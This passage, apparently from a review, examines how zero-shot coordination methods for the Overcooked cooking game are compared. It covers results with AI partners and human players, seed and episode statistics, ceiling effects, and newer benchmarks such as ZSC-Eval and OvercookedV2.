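These figures call for caution because Li and colleagues ran the test twice, with the same four rival methods but different versions of COLE, and got very different results for some of the rivals. Maximum Entropy Population scored 21 points in Counter Circuit in one run and 77 in the other. In Forced Coordination, its scores in those runs were 79 and 38.

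Replacing one partner can hardly explain this. If each average covers four partners, raising the Counter Circuit average by 55 points would require the score with the new COLE agent to be about 220 points higher than the score with the partner it replaced. That difference is larger than the average score of Gessler and colleagues' agents in that kitchen, even when paired with copies of themselves. Something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the choice of models or luck in the test games.

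The general claim that diversity methods beat self-play has better support than this one test. With human partners, CoMeDi beat self-play by at least one soup in two kitchens, in games about half the usual length. In the study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play's largest lead was over self-play. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Fictitious Co-Play also beat self-play by two soups in Cramped Room cross-play.

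### Diversity methods against each other

The Hidden-Utility Self-Play paper made an unusually careful comparison with earlier diversity methods. It trained all the methods itself, gave each a pool of 36 partners and the same amount of training, and tested the agents with the 2019 human proxy.

Under these conditions, the best methods scored almost the same. Hidden-Utility Self-Play led Maximum Entropy Population by 11 points in Asymmetric Advantages and trailed it by about 3 in each of the other two kitchens. Averaged over the three kitchens, its lead was 1.8 points, or one soup every 11 games.

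The lead in Asymmetric Advantages was small even though the kitchen allows much higher scores. When the same agent played there with a scripted partner that only puts onions into pots, it averaged 377 points, so the kitchen's cap is at least that high. With the human proxy, in the better starting position, Maximum Entropy Population scored 292 and Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 9 points more, which closed at most about a tenth of the gap to the cap. The human proxy may have limited both methods. The researchers call the improvement marginal and attribute this to the proxy's narrow range of behavior.

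Even this small lead depends on how the rival was trained. Maximum Entropy Population originally trained its agent more often with difficult partners. The researchers gave every partner an equal chance instead, because they found the original rule unhelpful overall. But the original rule did help in one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, where it raised the score from 203 to 219. Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 217 there, so it led by 14 points under the equal-chance rule but trailed by 2 under the original.

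Some diversity methods are better than others. In the same experiment, TrajeDi scored 57 points in Counter Circuit and Maximum Entropy Population scored 110, a gap of 2.7 soups. Both methods had the same proxy, pool size and training, so the gap shows that the test can separate diversity methods when one of them does badly.

COLE's lead over its rivals is larger, but very little of it comes from Cramped Room, where COLE scored 213 points with the trained agents, compared with 210 for population-based training and 207 for Fictitious Co-Play. Half of its total lead over Fictitious Co-Play came from Counter Circuit and only 5% from Cramped Room. In Asymmetric Advantages, COLE scored one point less than Maximum Entropy Population.

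Percentages can make such differences look larger. Li and colleagues also compared two versions of COLE that differ in how they decide which partners need more practice. With the human proxy in Forced Coordination, the better version scored 46 points against 24, a difference of 91%, or 1.1 soups per episode. The same version scored 1.5 soups more in Coordination Ring, but this was only 30% more because both scores were higher.

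The ranking of two methods can also change from paper to paper. Zhao and colleagues found Maximum Entropy Population ahead of Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens. In the Hidden-Utility Self-Play experiments, Maximum Entropy Population was slightly ahead in two kitchens and clearly ahead in Counter Circuit. Li and colleagues found it behind in three of the five. The three papers did not all use the same partners, which may explain some of the disagreement, but these results don't show that either method is generally better.

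### What happened when people played

The results with people differed from those with the human proxy. The Hidden-Utility Self-Play study had 60 volunteers in five groups, one for each kitchen. In Asymmetric Advantages, the method led with the proxy, but all the methods scored about the same with people. In Counter Circuit, it was level with Maximum Entropy Population with the proxy but significantly ahead with people.

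The recordings suggest that the Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent led in Counter Circuit because it passed onions across the central counter more successfully than its rivals. An agent has few chances to use this skill with a proxy that often stands still. Agents that tie with the proxy may therefore differ in ways that matter to people, and a lead with the proxy may disappear.

Li and colleagues tested COLE with 130 students. Each student played two games in every kitchen, one with COLE and one with an agent trained with self-play, population-based training, Fictitious Co-Play or Maximum Entropy Population. In Cramped Room, all the methods except self-play had similar scores. COLE did better than the other methods in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, but slightly worse than Maximum Entropy Population in Coordination Ring.

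As with the trained agents, Cramped Room separates self-play from the other methods but barely separates those methods from each other. Li and colleagues point out that two people can do well there with little cooperation.

They explain that the Maximum Entropy Population agent scored higher than COLE on Coordination Ring because people adapted to it. It always moved counterclockwise, so people soon learned what it would do. COLE changed its route depending on the situation, which led to more conflicts.

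Zhao and colleagues had described the opposite behavior in the same kitchen. Their Maximum Entropy Population agent delivered soups in either direction, depending on where the person stood. The two teams used nominally the same method, but only one team's agent adapted, so a method's name is evidently not enough to predict how its agents will behave.

### The 2026 study with 73 people

Zhang and colleagues compared a wider set of recent methods. Their own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, combines varied partners with varied kitchens. It first trains several agents by self-play on many generated kitchens and keeps early, middle and late snapshots of each. It then trains a new agent with these partners, again on generated kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the kitchen's next state, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do.

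The researchers recruited 73 people and assigned each to either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one 200-step game with each of six types of agent:

- Cross-Environment Co-Play
- Fictitious Co-Play
- Maximum Entropy Population
- CoMeDi
- PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner
- Jha and colleagues' method, which uses self-play on generated kitchens without a population of partners

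For each game, the software picked one of eight agents trained by that method from different seeds, so a single lucky training run is less likely to have decided the result.

Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly more than every rival across the two kitchens. Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The scores appear only in charts, so the margin can't be converted exactly into soups. Nobody played in Cramped Room or Asymmetric Advantages, so the lead can't come from those kitchens, and in that respect it is better evidence about coordination than an average over all five.

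The games were short, however. In Sarkar and colleagues' study, which seems to have used games of the same length, human-agent pairs delivered between 2.1 and 3.7 soups on average in Coordination Ring. At that rate, one extra soup is an improvement of about a quarter to a half, and many small differences in skill would not change the score.

The six methods did not include plain self-play in a single kitchen, so the study can't show how much each diversity method gained over it with these participants. The most useful comparison is between Cross-Environment Co-Play and Jha and colleagues' method. Both train on generated kitchens, but only Cross-Environment Co-Play adds a separate population of partners, so its lead is evidence that varied partners still help an agent that has already practised in many kitchens.

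The evidence is confounded because Cross-Environment Co-Play also adds the prediction task. When Zhang and colleagues removed that task, cross-play scores clearly fell. Part of the lead over Jha and colleagues' method must therefore come from prediction itself or from how prediction helps the agent learn from its partners, and the study with people doesn't separate the two.

A more varied population doesn't explain the lead either, judging by the Jensen-Shannon divergence of each method's partners.

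| Kitchen | Cross-Environment Co-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy Population | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.245 | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.456 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.334 | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.493 |

In both kitchens where people played, the winning agent had trained with the least varied partners and CoMeDi had trained with the most varied. The measure covers one kitchen at a time, so it leaves out the variety that the partners showed across thousands of other kitchens. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more varied partners alone lead to a higher score.

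How the agent learned to use that experience may matter more. Zhang and colleagues found a situation in Coordination Ring where one pot needs one more onion and the other needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the closer pot, which needs two, and leaves the partner to bring the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to complete the soup in the other pot itself.

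In all five kitchens, the agent's choices depended on its partner's level of training more than chance would explain. This was true even in Cramped Room, where the agent tended to keep away from an unskilled partner. An agent can therefore adapt to its partner in a kitchen where adapting can raise the score only slightly.

### One baseline, many scores

Fictitious Co-Play has become a standard baseline for new methods, so its scores show how much one method's results can vary when different teams train it. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have written more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked. A weak version of a popular baseline could make many of the methods in those papers look better than they are.

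The clearest evidence comes from tests with the 2019 human proxy. The Hidden-Utility Self-Play paper gives the best score that any earlier method had achieved with this proxy, along with scores for its own retrained versions of the older methods. Zhao and colleagues had already tested Fictitious Co-Play with the same proxy, so its earlier score can't have been higher than that previous best. Fictitious Co-Play therefore improved by at least the difference between its retrained score and the previous best.

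| Kitchen and agent's position | Previous best by any method | Fictitious Co-Play, retrained | Minimum improvement | Hidden-Utility Self-Play's lead over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages, first | 141.1 | 282.8 | 141.7 | 17.5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, second | 84.6 | 203.8 | 119.2 | 13.3 |
| Coordination Ring, first | 92.7 | 161.3 | 68.6 | −1.3 |
| Coordination Ring, second | 107.3 | 161.0 | 53.7 | −0.4 |
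| Counter Circuit, first | 54.5 | 95.9 | 41.4 | 11.5 |
| Counter Circuit, second | 55.8 | 92.7 | 36.9 | 13.9 |

When retrained, Fictitious Co-Play gained at least 1.8 soups in each position in Counter Circuit and at least seven in one position in Asymmetric Advantages. The newer method's largest lead over the retrained version was less than one soup. In every row, retraining Fictitious Co-Play made at least 2.6 times as much difference as replacing it with the newer method.

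The basic idea of Fictitious Co-Play had not changed. The retrained agents had a network with memory, so they could use what a partner had done earlier in the game, and they trained with a larger pool of partners than in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The developers also ran 300 training games in parallel, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 50, and let each agent learn from games with many partners at once. The developers don't separate the effects of these changes, but none of the changes is a new way of making partners diverse.

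Scores with other partners also vary between papers, partly because the partners differ. In Cramped Room, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 207 points with Li and colleagues' trained agents, while *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports an average of 227 in cross-play. In Forced Coordination, it averaged 62 with Li and colleagues' agents, while *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* reports averages of 56 or 19, depending on the starting position.

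COLE's results show that combining scores from different papers can be misleading. Li and colleagues found that COLE outscored Fictitious Co-Play with the human proxy in all five kitchens. Yet COLE averaged 149 points in Asymmetric Advantages, 129 in Coordination Ring and 82 in Counter Circuit, while the retrained Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 243, 161 and 94 in the same kitchens. Both evaluations used a proxy from Carroll and colleagues and ran for 400 steps.

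Fictitious Co-Play therefore scores well below COLE in one paper, but its scores in another are higher than COLE's in all three kitchens. COLE might improve just as much with the same training, and might then lead again. Li and colleagues' experiment shows that COLE did better than the version of Fictitious Co-Play they trained, but not that it would beat a well-trained version.

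## What seeds, episodes and participants allow a margin to show

A score such as 213 points comes from agents that were trained from particular seeds and played a limited number of episodes with particular partners. Repeating the experiment would give a different score even with the same method. To judge a margin of half a soup, we need to know how much scores vary across seeds, episodes and partners.

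### Sources of chance

The training seed is often the largest source of variation in scores. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent to one laboratory rat and the algorithm that produces it to a subspecies of rat. We learn little about the subspecies by watching one rat run a maze. Agents from the same algorithm can differ because their neural networks start with different random weights and they then have different experiences.

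Partner-diversity methods have two training stages, so a full repeat requires a new population as well as a new agent. For tests with AI partners, Strouse and colleagues trained five separate agents for most methods. For the method in which a population of agents learns together, they trained one population of 32 and tested its first five members. Those five had learned from each other, so they may differ less than agents from separate populations would.

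The spread in scores between agents also depends on their partners. Strouse and colleagues tested each of their five Fictitious Co-Play agents with one human proxy, with five untrained agents, and with 60 self-play agents of mixed skill. The standard deviation between the five agents was 0.5 soups with the proxy, 0.2 with the untrained partners and 0.1 with the 60 self-play partners. Averaging over many partners reduces the effect of an agent doing unusually well or badly with one of them, and the extra games reduce the spread further. The pattern was weaker for the version with varied neural networks, where the standard deviations were 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. None of these figures accounts for the choice of proxy, and another proxy might have raised or lowered all five scores together.

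Researchers can remove the effect of the starting position by testing both positions equally often. Otherwise, it can change the average score a lot. In Asymmetric Advantages, Yu and colleagues' retrained Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 283 points in one position and 204 in the other. Playing 60% of the games from the better position, instead of half, would have raised their overall average by about eight points.

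The last source of variation is the episode. In the original kitchens, the players always start in the same places and every action has a fixed result, so two episodes by the same pair differ only if an agent chooses some actions at random. If both agents always take their most likely action, every episode is identical, and running 500 gives no more information than running one.

### More episodes can't replace training runs

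Suppose agents from different training runs of one method have average scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one agent's score varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the value of one soup. After 500 episodes, we know that agent's average to within about 1.8 points. But if the researchers trained the method again, the new agent's average could easily be 10 or 20 points away, and the first agent's 500 episodes don't measure that difference.

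The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the average we would get from endless repeats. With n training runs and m episodes for each, it is

√(10²/n + 20²/(nm))

The table shows four ways to divide 500 episodes.

| Training runs | Episodes for each | Standard error of the method's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 50 | 3.3 points |
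| 50 | 10 | 1.7 points |

Giving each of the five agents 500 episodes instead of 100 would reduce the standard error only from 4.6 to 4.5. Adding more training runs would reduce it much further, but this takes a lot of computation. Strouse and colleagues report that training took three to eight days, with one graphics processor for each agent.

### Two methods with five seeds each

Now suppose researchers train two methods from five seeds each, test every agent for long enough that episode luck no longer matters, and again find a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

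√(10²/5 + 10²/5) ≈ 6.3 points

A t-test is the usual way to compare two averages from small samples. With ten runs split between two groups, the difference must be at least 2.31 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. That is 14.6 points, or about three-quarters of a soup.

The experiment would still miss a true difference of that size about half the time, because chance would push the measured difference below the threshold. It would detect a difference four times in five only if one method were truly about 20 points better, which is one soup per episode.

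| Seeds per method | Smallest significant difference | True difference detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 points | 31 points |
| 5 | 15 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 9 points | 13 points |
| 20 | 6 points | 9 points |
| 64 | 3.5 points | 5 points |

Many reported margins between diversity methods are smaller than one soup. If results vary this much between seeds, a five-seed experiment will usually miss a real margin of that size.

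Experiments that find a significant difference tend to exaggerate it. If one method is truly five points better, a five-seed experiment gives a significant result only about one time in nine, and the margin it measures must be around 15 points to be significant. A reader who sees only the significant results would think the advantage was about three times its true size.

The standard deviation of 10 is an assumption, and five runs are too few to check it well. If five agents' scores have a standard deviation of 10, the true value could plausibly be from 6 to 29. The standard deviation also depends on the kitchen. For Gessler and colleagues' ten agents, the standard deviation of self-play scores is 1 point in Forced Coordination and 14 in Counter Circuit. With a standard deviation of 14 and five seeds, the two thresholds rise to about 20 and 28 points.

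The t-test also assumes that the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, an assumption that fails if most agents do well and a few get stuck. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which several 95% confidence intervals based on ten runs missed the true average, and they needed about 20 to 30 runs to get reliable intervals.

### What the ± means

Papers often print a number after a ± sign without making clear what it measures. A standard deviation describes how much the agents differ, and it stays about the same as researchers train more of them. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so it shrinks with more runs.

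Suppose five agents from method A average 190, 190, 200, 210 and 210 points, and each agent from method B scores 12 points more than its counterpart. The averages are 200 and 212, and both standard deviations are 10. Here are four ways to show the same results.

| Meaning of ± | Method A | Method B | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 200 ± 10 | 212 ± 10 | Yes |
| Standard error | 200 ± 4.5 | 212 ± 4.5 | No |
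| 75% confidence interval | 200 ± 6.0 | 212 ± 6.0 | Barely |
| 95% confidence interval | 200 ± 12.4 | 212 ± 12.4 | Yes |

Method B seems clearly better on a chart whose error bars show standard errors, but the methods look hard to separate if the bars show standard deviations. The t-test gives a p-value of about .09 whichever bars are drawn, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

Even when a paper defines its ±, the numbers may not fit the definition. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 algorithms for training teams of agents and describes its results as averages over five seeds with 75% confidence intervals. In Cramped Room, one algorithm scores 186.67 ± 133.00 and another 86.67 ± 122.57. If the ± is a standard deviation, three runs scoring 300, 260 and 0 would give exactly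 the first result, and runs scoring 260, 0 and 0 would give the second. The figures for these two algorithms therefore probably come from three runs, not five. If so, no run of the first algorithm scored close to its average of 187, since two scored at least 260 and the third never delivered a soup.

### Ten agents make 90 pairings but are still ten agents

The 90 cross-play pairings from Gessler and colleagues provide less evidence than 90 independent ones would, because they come from only ten trained agents. Each agent appears in 18 pairings, so one bad training run can lower all 18 scores.

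In Coordination Ring, this could produce a large margin by chance. In the earlier model, where matching pairs score 214 points and clashing pairs score zero, an even split between the two directions gives a cross-play average of 95. If eight of the ten agents learn the same direction, the average rises to 138 because more of the pairs match. A split at least that uneven happens in about 11% of experiments if each agent is equally likely to learn either direction. Two teams could therefore use the same method and report averages 43 points apart, and running more episodes would not reveal the mistake.

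On Forced Coordination, dependence between pairings could more than quadruple the standard error. Cross-play scores there have a standard deviation of 70 points between pairings. If the 90 pairings are independent, the standard error is 70/√90, or about 7 points. But if each pairing's score depends on the sum of the two agents' individual abilities, the 90 pairings count as only five independent ones, the number of separate pairs that ten agents can form at once. The standard error is then 70/√5, or about 31 points.

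The true standard error is probably between 7 and 31 points. This uncertainty affects even the 55-point improvement, from 138 to 193, after state augmentation. That improvement is about seven standard errors if all the pairings are independent, but less than two on the most cautious assumption.

Researchers can better estimate the uncertainty in a cross-play average by resampling whole agents instead of pairings. They draw ten agents at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculate the cross-play average for that group, leaving out pairings of an agent with itself. After thousands of draws, the spread of the averages shows how much the result depends on which agents training happened to produce.

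### A significant margin near the cap can be trivial

Scores near a cap vary less because they can only move down. In Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues' ten self-play agents average 259 points when paired with copies of themselves, with a standard deviation of 1. If a second method's ten agents averaged 261 with the same spread, the difference would be highly significant (p < .001), although it amounts to one extra soup in every ten episodes. Very few people would notice that, and we could learn almost nothing from it about which agent is the better partner.

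Larger differences in skill can also almost disappear from the scores. Suppose two players in a simple kitchen sometimes jam a corridor, and each jam loses them one soup, worth 20 points. Agents from one method jam once in 20 episodes, and agents from another jam once in five. The second method's agents jam four times as often but score only three points less per episode on average. In a harder kitchen with ten times as many jams for both methods, the gap would be 30 points.

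A tie near the cap is therefore poor evidence that two methods are equally good. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) warn more generally in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a non-significant result doesn't show there is no effect, and that a significant effect can be trivial.

To support a claim that two methods are equal, researchers could use an equivalence test. They would choose in advance the largest difference they consider unimportant, such as 10 points, and check that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10. With five seeds per method and a standard deviation of 10, that interval extends almost 12 points either side of the measured difference, so even two identical averages would fail. About 18 seeds per method would give an 80% chance of passing when the methods really are equal.

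Near a cap, though, an equivalence test is too easy to pass. The two methods averaging 259 and 261 would pass comfortably, but this would show only that their scores are equivalent in that kitchen with those partners. To show that the test could have detected a difference in coordination, the researchers should include a method they know to be worse with strangers and check that it scores clearly lower.

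A small spread also doesn't prove that a cap is near. Papadopoulos and colleagues report 280 ± 0.00 points in Cramped Room for two different algorithms. That is the cap for 400 steps, but a third algorithm averages 286.8, so the episodes must have been longer or the rules different. The default length in the team's software is 500 steps, for which the earlier count gives a cap of 17 soups, or 340 points. If they used that default, the two algorithms tied three soups below the cap, perhaps because all their agents repeated the same slightly slow routine.

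### Six soups per game with a person

Studies with people often use short games, so few scores are possible. In a 200-step game in Cramped Room, where the cap is six soups, every pair with a steady cycle of 28 to 33 steps delivers six if the first soup is ready as early as possible, and every pair with a cycle of 34 to 41 steps delivers five. Pairs that would score 240, 260 and 280 points in a 400-step game therefore all score 120 in the 200-step game.

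The number of participants limits precision too. Sarkar and colleagues' 25 participants played two games with each agent in each kitchen. If a person's score with the same agent varies by about one soup from game to game, and everyone benefits equally from the better agent, the study would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.6 soups. Detecting a difference of 0.1 soups would take nearly 800 participants. In practice, some people score better with one agent and some with another, so the study would need even more.

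Adding participants doesn't replace training runs either. In Strouse and colleagues' study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play led self-play by more than 12 standard errors (t(1707) = 12.3). The degrees of freedom are so high because the analysis counts individual games. It accounts for differences between participants but not between training runs, so the result is very strong evidence about the agents those people played with and weaker evidence about new agents trained by the same methods. The tests with AI partners used five training runs, which partly addresses this problem. Zhang and colleagues address it more directly by using eight agents per method.

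### Choosing what to test and report

Researchers also choose which kitchens, partners and rival methods to include, and these choices can determine which method wins. In an extreme example from Papadopoulos and colleagues, the algorithms MAPPO and MAA2C are only seven points apart in Cramped Room, but in Asymmetric Advantages MAA2C averages 488 points and MAPPO less than one. In Coordination Ring, none of the algorithms with a reported score averages even one point, which is a floor effect. Someone who saw results from only one of these kitchens could conclude that the two algorithms are about equally good, that MAA2C is vastly better, or that both are useless.

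Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, showed the same danger with results from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular set of combat maps for teams of agents. In the original data from 14 maps, the algorithm QMIX beat another, VDN. When the researchers kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common kind of selection, the difference in final performance disappeared and VDN seemed to learn faster.

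A reader cannot tell whether the authors chose a subset before or after seeing the results. Even without selection, a paper that compares two equal methods can show a significant difference by chance. With five kitchens and three kinds of partner, it makes 15 comparisons. If these were independent, 54% of such papers would have at least one difference significant at the 5% level.

Gorsane and colleagues also surveyed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published between 2016 and 2022, and found that a third gave no measure of uncertainty. Reported results for QMIX on one StarCraft map differed between papers even when they used the same version of the game and the same amount of training, much as reported results for Fictitious Co-Play vary in Overcooked. By 2021, the best algorithms won close to 100% of games on most of the popular StarCraft maps, so scores there were also nearing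 a ceiling.

Their proposed standard includes:

- ten training runs per method
- 32 test episodes at each check during training, and 320 for the final score
- 95% confidence intervals
- a fixed set of maps, chosen by the designers of the benchmark
- the same computing budget for tuning every method, including the baselines
- public results for every run

Ten runs are twice as many as several Overcooked studies have used. But if scores vary by 10 points between seeds, ten runs are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Following the ten-run standard would therefore still leave many margins of half a soup undecided.

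Agarwal and colleagues found that three to ten runs were normal in deep reinforcement learning. They trained algorithms 100 times each and showed that rankings based on a few runs can easily change. They recommend reporting intervals instead of single averages, and Gorsane and colleagues adopted several of their other suggestions.

The interquartile mean, which both papers favor, needs care in Overcooked. It drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest, which prevents a few extreme runs from dominating, but in cross-play the extreme results may be the failures that matter most. In the earlier example for Forced Coordination, half of the pairings score 199 points, 35% score 110 and 15% score zero, for an average of 138. The interquartile mean is about 155, and it would be the same if the failed pairings had scored 110. A performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues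 also recommend, would show the failures because it plots the share of results above each possible score.

The other calculation is the rescaling that Gorsane and colleagues use before combining tasks, which sets the lowest result on each task to zero and the highest to one. If two good methods scored 257 and 259 in Cramped Room, this would turn their two-point margin into the largest possible difference and give it as much weight as a 100-point margin in Counter Circuit. Dividing each score by the kitchen's cap, or by the best response's score with the same partner, would keep the margin small.

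## Tests that leave more room to tell methods apart

Training more agents gives a more precise estimate of a small margin, but it can't reveal a difference that the scores don't reflect. That requires a test on which better and worse agents get clearly different scores, so researchers have tried changing the kitchens, the recipes, the partners and the scoring. Some of the new tests separate the methods more clearly, but others are so hard that most methods score near zero, which replaces the ceiling effect with a floor effect.

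### New maps and recipes

Two redesigned versions of the test leave out Cramped Room. Yu and colleagues dropped it when they added tomato orders. *ZSC-Eval* keeps the other four original kitchens and gives no reason for dropping Cramped Room, though it does criticize some of the usual kitchens as too simple to show what an agent can do.

That complaint is about Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages. The developers compared seven training methods and found that these two kitchens did not separate them, partly because plain self-play did well there. Self-play's success is surprising in Forced Coordination, where Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents lost 61 points with strangers. The two studies used different partners, and the developers' software also blocks some useless actions, such as repeatedly walking into a counter, which may have kept self-play agents from getting stuck.

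The developers then built kitchens that require more interaction. Bothway Coordination resembles Forced Coordination, but both players can reach onions and pots. They still need each other because only one side has the plates and the serving area, but they can divide the work in more ways and spend less time waiting. Blocked Corridor connects two halves of a kitchen by a passage one player wide. The players can pass items along the counters, or one can step aside while the other carries an onion through.

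They also added recipes to three of the original kitchens. In Forced Coordination and Coordination Ring, players can make five soups from onions and tomatoes, and the soups earn different rewards. In Counter Circuit, which is already hard, the recipes differ only in the number of onions.

The methods differed more in the new kitchens and with the extra recipes, although the scores appear only in charts. Training with a larger population of partners clearly helped when there were several recipes but not when there was only one, so a test with a single recipe can fail to show this benefit.

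Gessler and colleagues added broccoli and a sign showing the current order to Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages. Their self-play agents learned to cook the right soup, but the researchers thought the extra recipes alone still left coordination easy. A player who can see the sign only has to start cooking, and the partner can tell from the ingredients which soup it is.

### Hidden orders and random starts

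Nothing in the original kitchens is random, so two perfect players could each memorize 400 moves and play without looking at the kitchen. Hiding part of the kitchen from them would therefore make no difference.

OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' redesigned game, removes this possibility. Players start in random places and see only two tiles in each direction. The game picks a new order after every delivery, and only one player can see the sign that shows it, so the other has to find out what to cook. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so an agent that ignores its partner and alternates between two recipes would score zero on average.

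The researchers designed three kinds of kitchen, each in a simple and a more complex version:

- In Grounded Coordination, the player who sees the order can press a button that shows it to the partner, at a small cost in points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but both players can see whether a delivery was correct. They have to work out a signal during the game, for example that an onion on the middle counter means onion soup.
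- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor a delivery signal. One player has to show the order by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

In all of these, self-play agents can develop a private code during training that a new partner won't know. Other-Play, one of the four methods in the test, tries to prevent such codes by randomly swapping the ingredients' labels for each agent during training. One agent's onion may then be the other's broccoli, so they can't rely on a code based on ingredient names.

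The table shows each method's average scores across ten agents. The first number in each cell is the score when an agent plays with a copy of itself, and the second is the score when agents from separate training runs play together. The approximate figure is calculated from the reported gap.

| Kitchen | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
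| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | ≈180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

These kitchens leave plenty of room for methods to differ, since pairs of copies score well over 100 points in every one. State augmentation nearly closed the gap in the original Forced Coordination, but it makes little difference in several of these kitchens. In the wide Demo Cook kitchen, the gap falls only from 140 to 138. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, it falls from 138 to 54, so some of the loss there comes from unfamiliar situations.

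The ranking of the methods also changes. Fictitious Co-Play has the best cross-play score in the first four kitchens and the worst in both Demo Cook kitchens, a difference that an average over all six would hide.

However, many of the cross-play scores are so low that we can't learn much about coordination from them. Two players who stand still for the whole game score zero. In the simple Test-Time Protocol kitchen, strangers trained by self-play do worse than that, scoring −81, so they deliver about four more wrong soups than right ones. Fictitious Co-Play's 6 points could come from a pair that hardly delivers anything or from one that delivers many soups and gets almost half of them wrong. We could tell which from counts of right and wrong deliveries.

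The first explanation is quite likely, because the Fictitious Co-Play agents score only 35 with their own copies in that kitchen. The researchers suggest that their population of eight agents, with three snapshots of each, may have been too small. Some of the method's lead over the others may come from serving fewer wrong soups rather than from understanding the partner better.

Its nine-point lead over Other-Play in the same kitchen is also uncertain. The two methods' scores have standard deviations of 29 and 51 points across pairings. Even if all 90 pairings for each method were independent, the lead would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

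### Partners chosen for what they demand

Researchers can also keep the original kitchens and change who the agent plays with. *ZSC-Eval* is mainly a way of building a varied set of test partners and scoring agents fairly with them. It works in four steps:

1. The developers make up reward functions that add likes and dislikes to the normal game reward. A partner might gain 10 points for picking up a dish, or lose 20 for putting an ingredient in a pot. Each partner has at most three such preferences.
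2. They train a partner on each reward function, together with a second agent that only wants to deliver soups. The second agent becomes an approximate best response to the first.
3. They discard partners that can't complete a delivery even with their best response. This leaves up to 194 candidates.
4. They choose a small group whose best responses differ as much as possible, then add earlier snapshots of those partners that score about half as much.

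Step 4 compares the best responses because two partners can behave differently and still need the same help. One partner in Cramped Room might take onions only from the left dispenser and another only from the right, but the agent should fetch dishes and serve in either case. Including both partners would make the test longer without testing another skill.

To measure how much the best responses differ, the developers count events in each one's games, such as onions picked up and soups delivered. They put the similarities between these counts in a matrix and calculate its determinant, which is large when the best responses differ and zero when two are the same. For two best responses, if we scale both sets of counts to length one, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is their similarity. A similarity of 0.9 gives a determinant of 0.19, and a similarity of zero gives 1.

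The score for each partner B is called best-response proximity:

J(A, B) / J(best response to B, B)

It applies the idea behind Carroll and colleagues' gold standard to 20 or 30 partners per kitchen instead of one. In the earlier example from Forced Coordination, the faster agent scored 180 and the slower agent 120 with the ordinary partner, and both scored 100 with the slow partner. If the faster agent is the best response to both partners, the slower agent's proximity is 120/180, or 0.67, with the ordinary partner and 100/100, or 1, with the slow one.

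Best-response proximity doesn't separate the two agents when the slow partner limits both their scores. But it does show whether they could have scored more, which a raw score of 100 doesn't. Neither could have if they tie at 1, while both could have if they tie at 0.6. As with the gold standard, though, if the trained best response misses a better strategy, every agent seems closer to the limit than it is.

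When the developers split the partners into weaker and stronger halves, current methods had lower proximity with the stronger half. They think this is because training populations contain too few kinds of expert. Another possibility is that the score cap with a weak partner is low, so it is easy to reach. In either case, agents have more room to improve with skilled partners than with weak ones.

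#### Do these partners agree with people?

To test the method against games with people, the developers collected usable results from 145 participants, who each played with seven agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. They then ranked five of the methods by their scores with people and compared that ranking with the rankings from three kinds of artificial partner. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and −1 means one reverses the other.

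Self-play came last in every ranking, which raises the correlations but doesn't help in choosing between diversity methods. The last column gives the correlation for the other four methods only.

| Kitchen | Test partners | All five methods | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring | Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 |
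| Counter Circuit | ZSC-Eval's partners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Human proxy | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | 0.10 | −0.80 |

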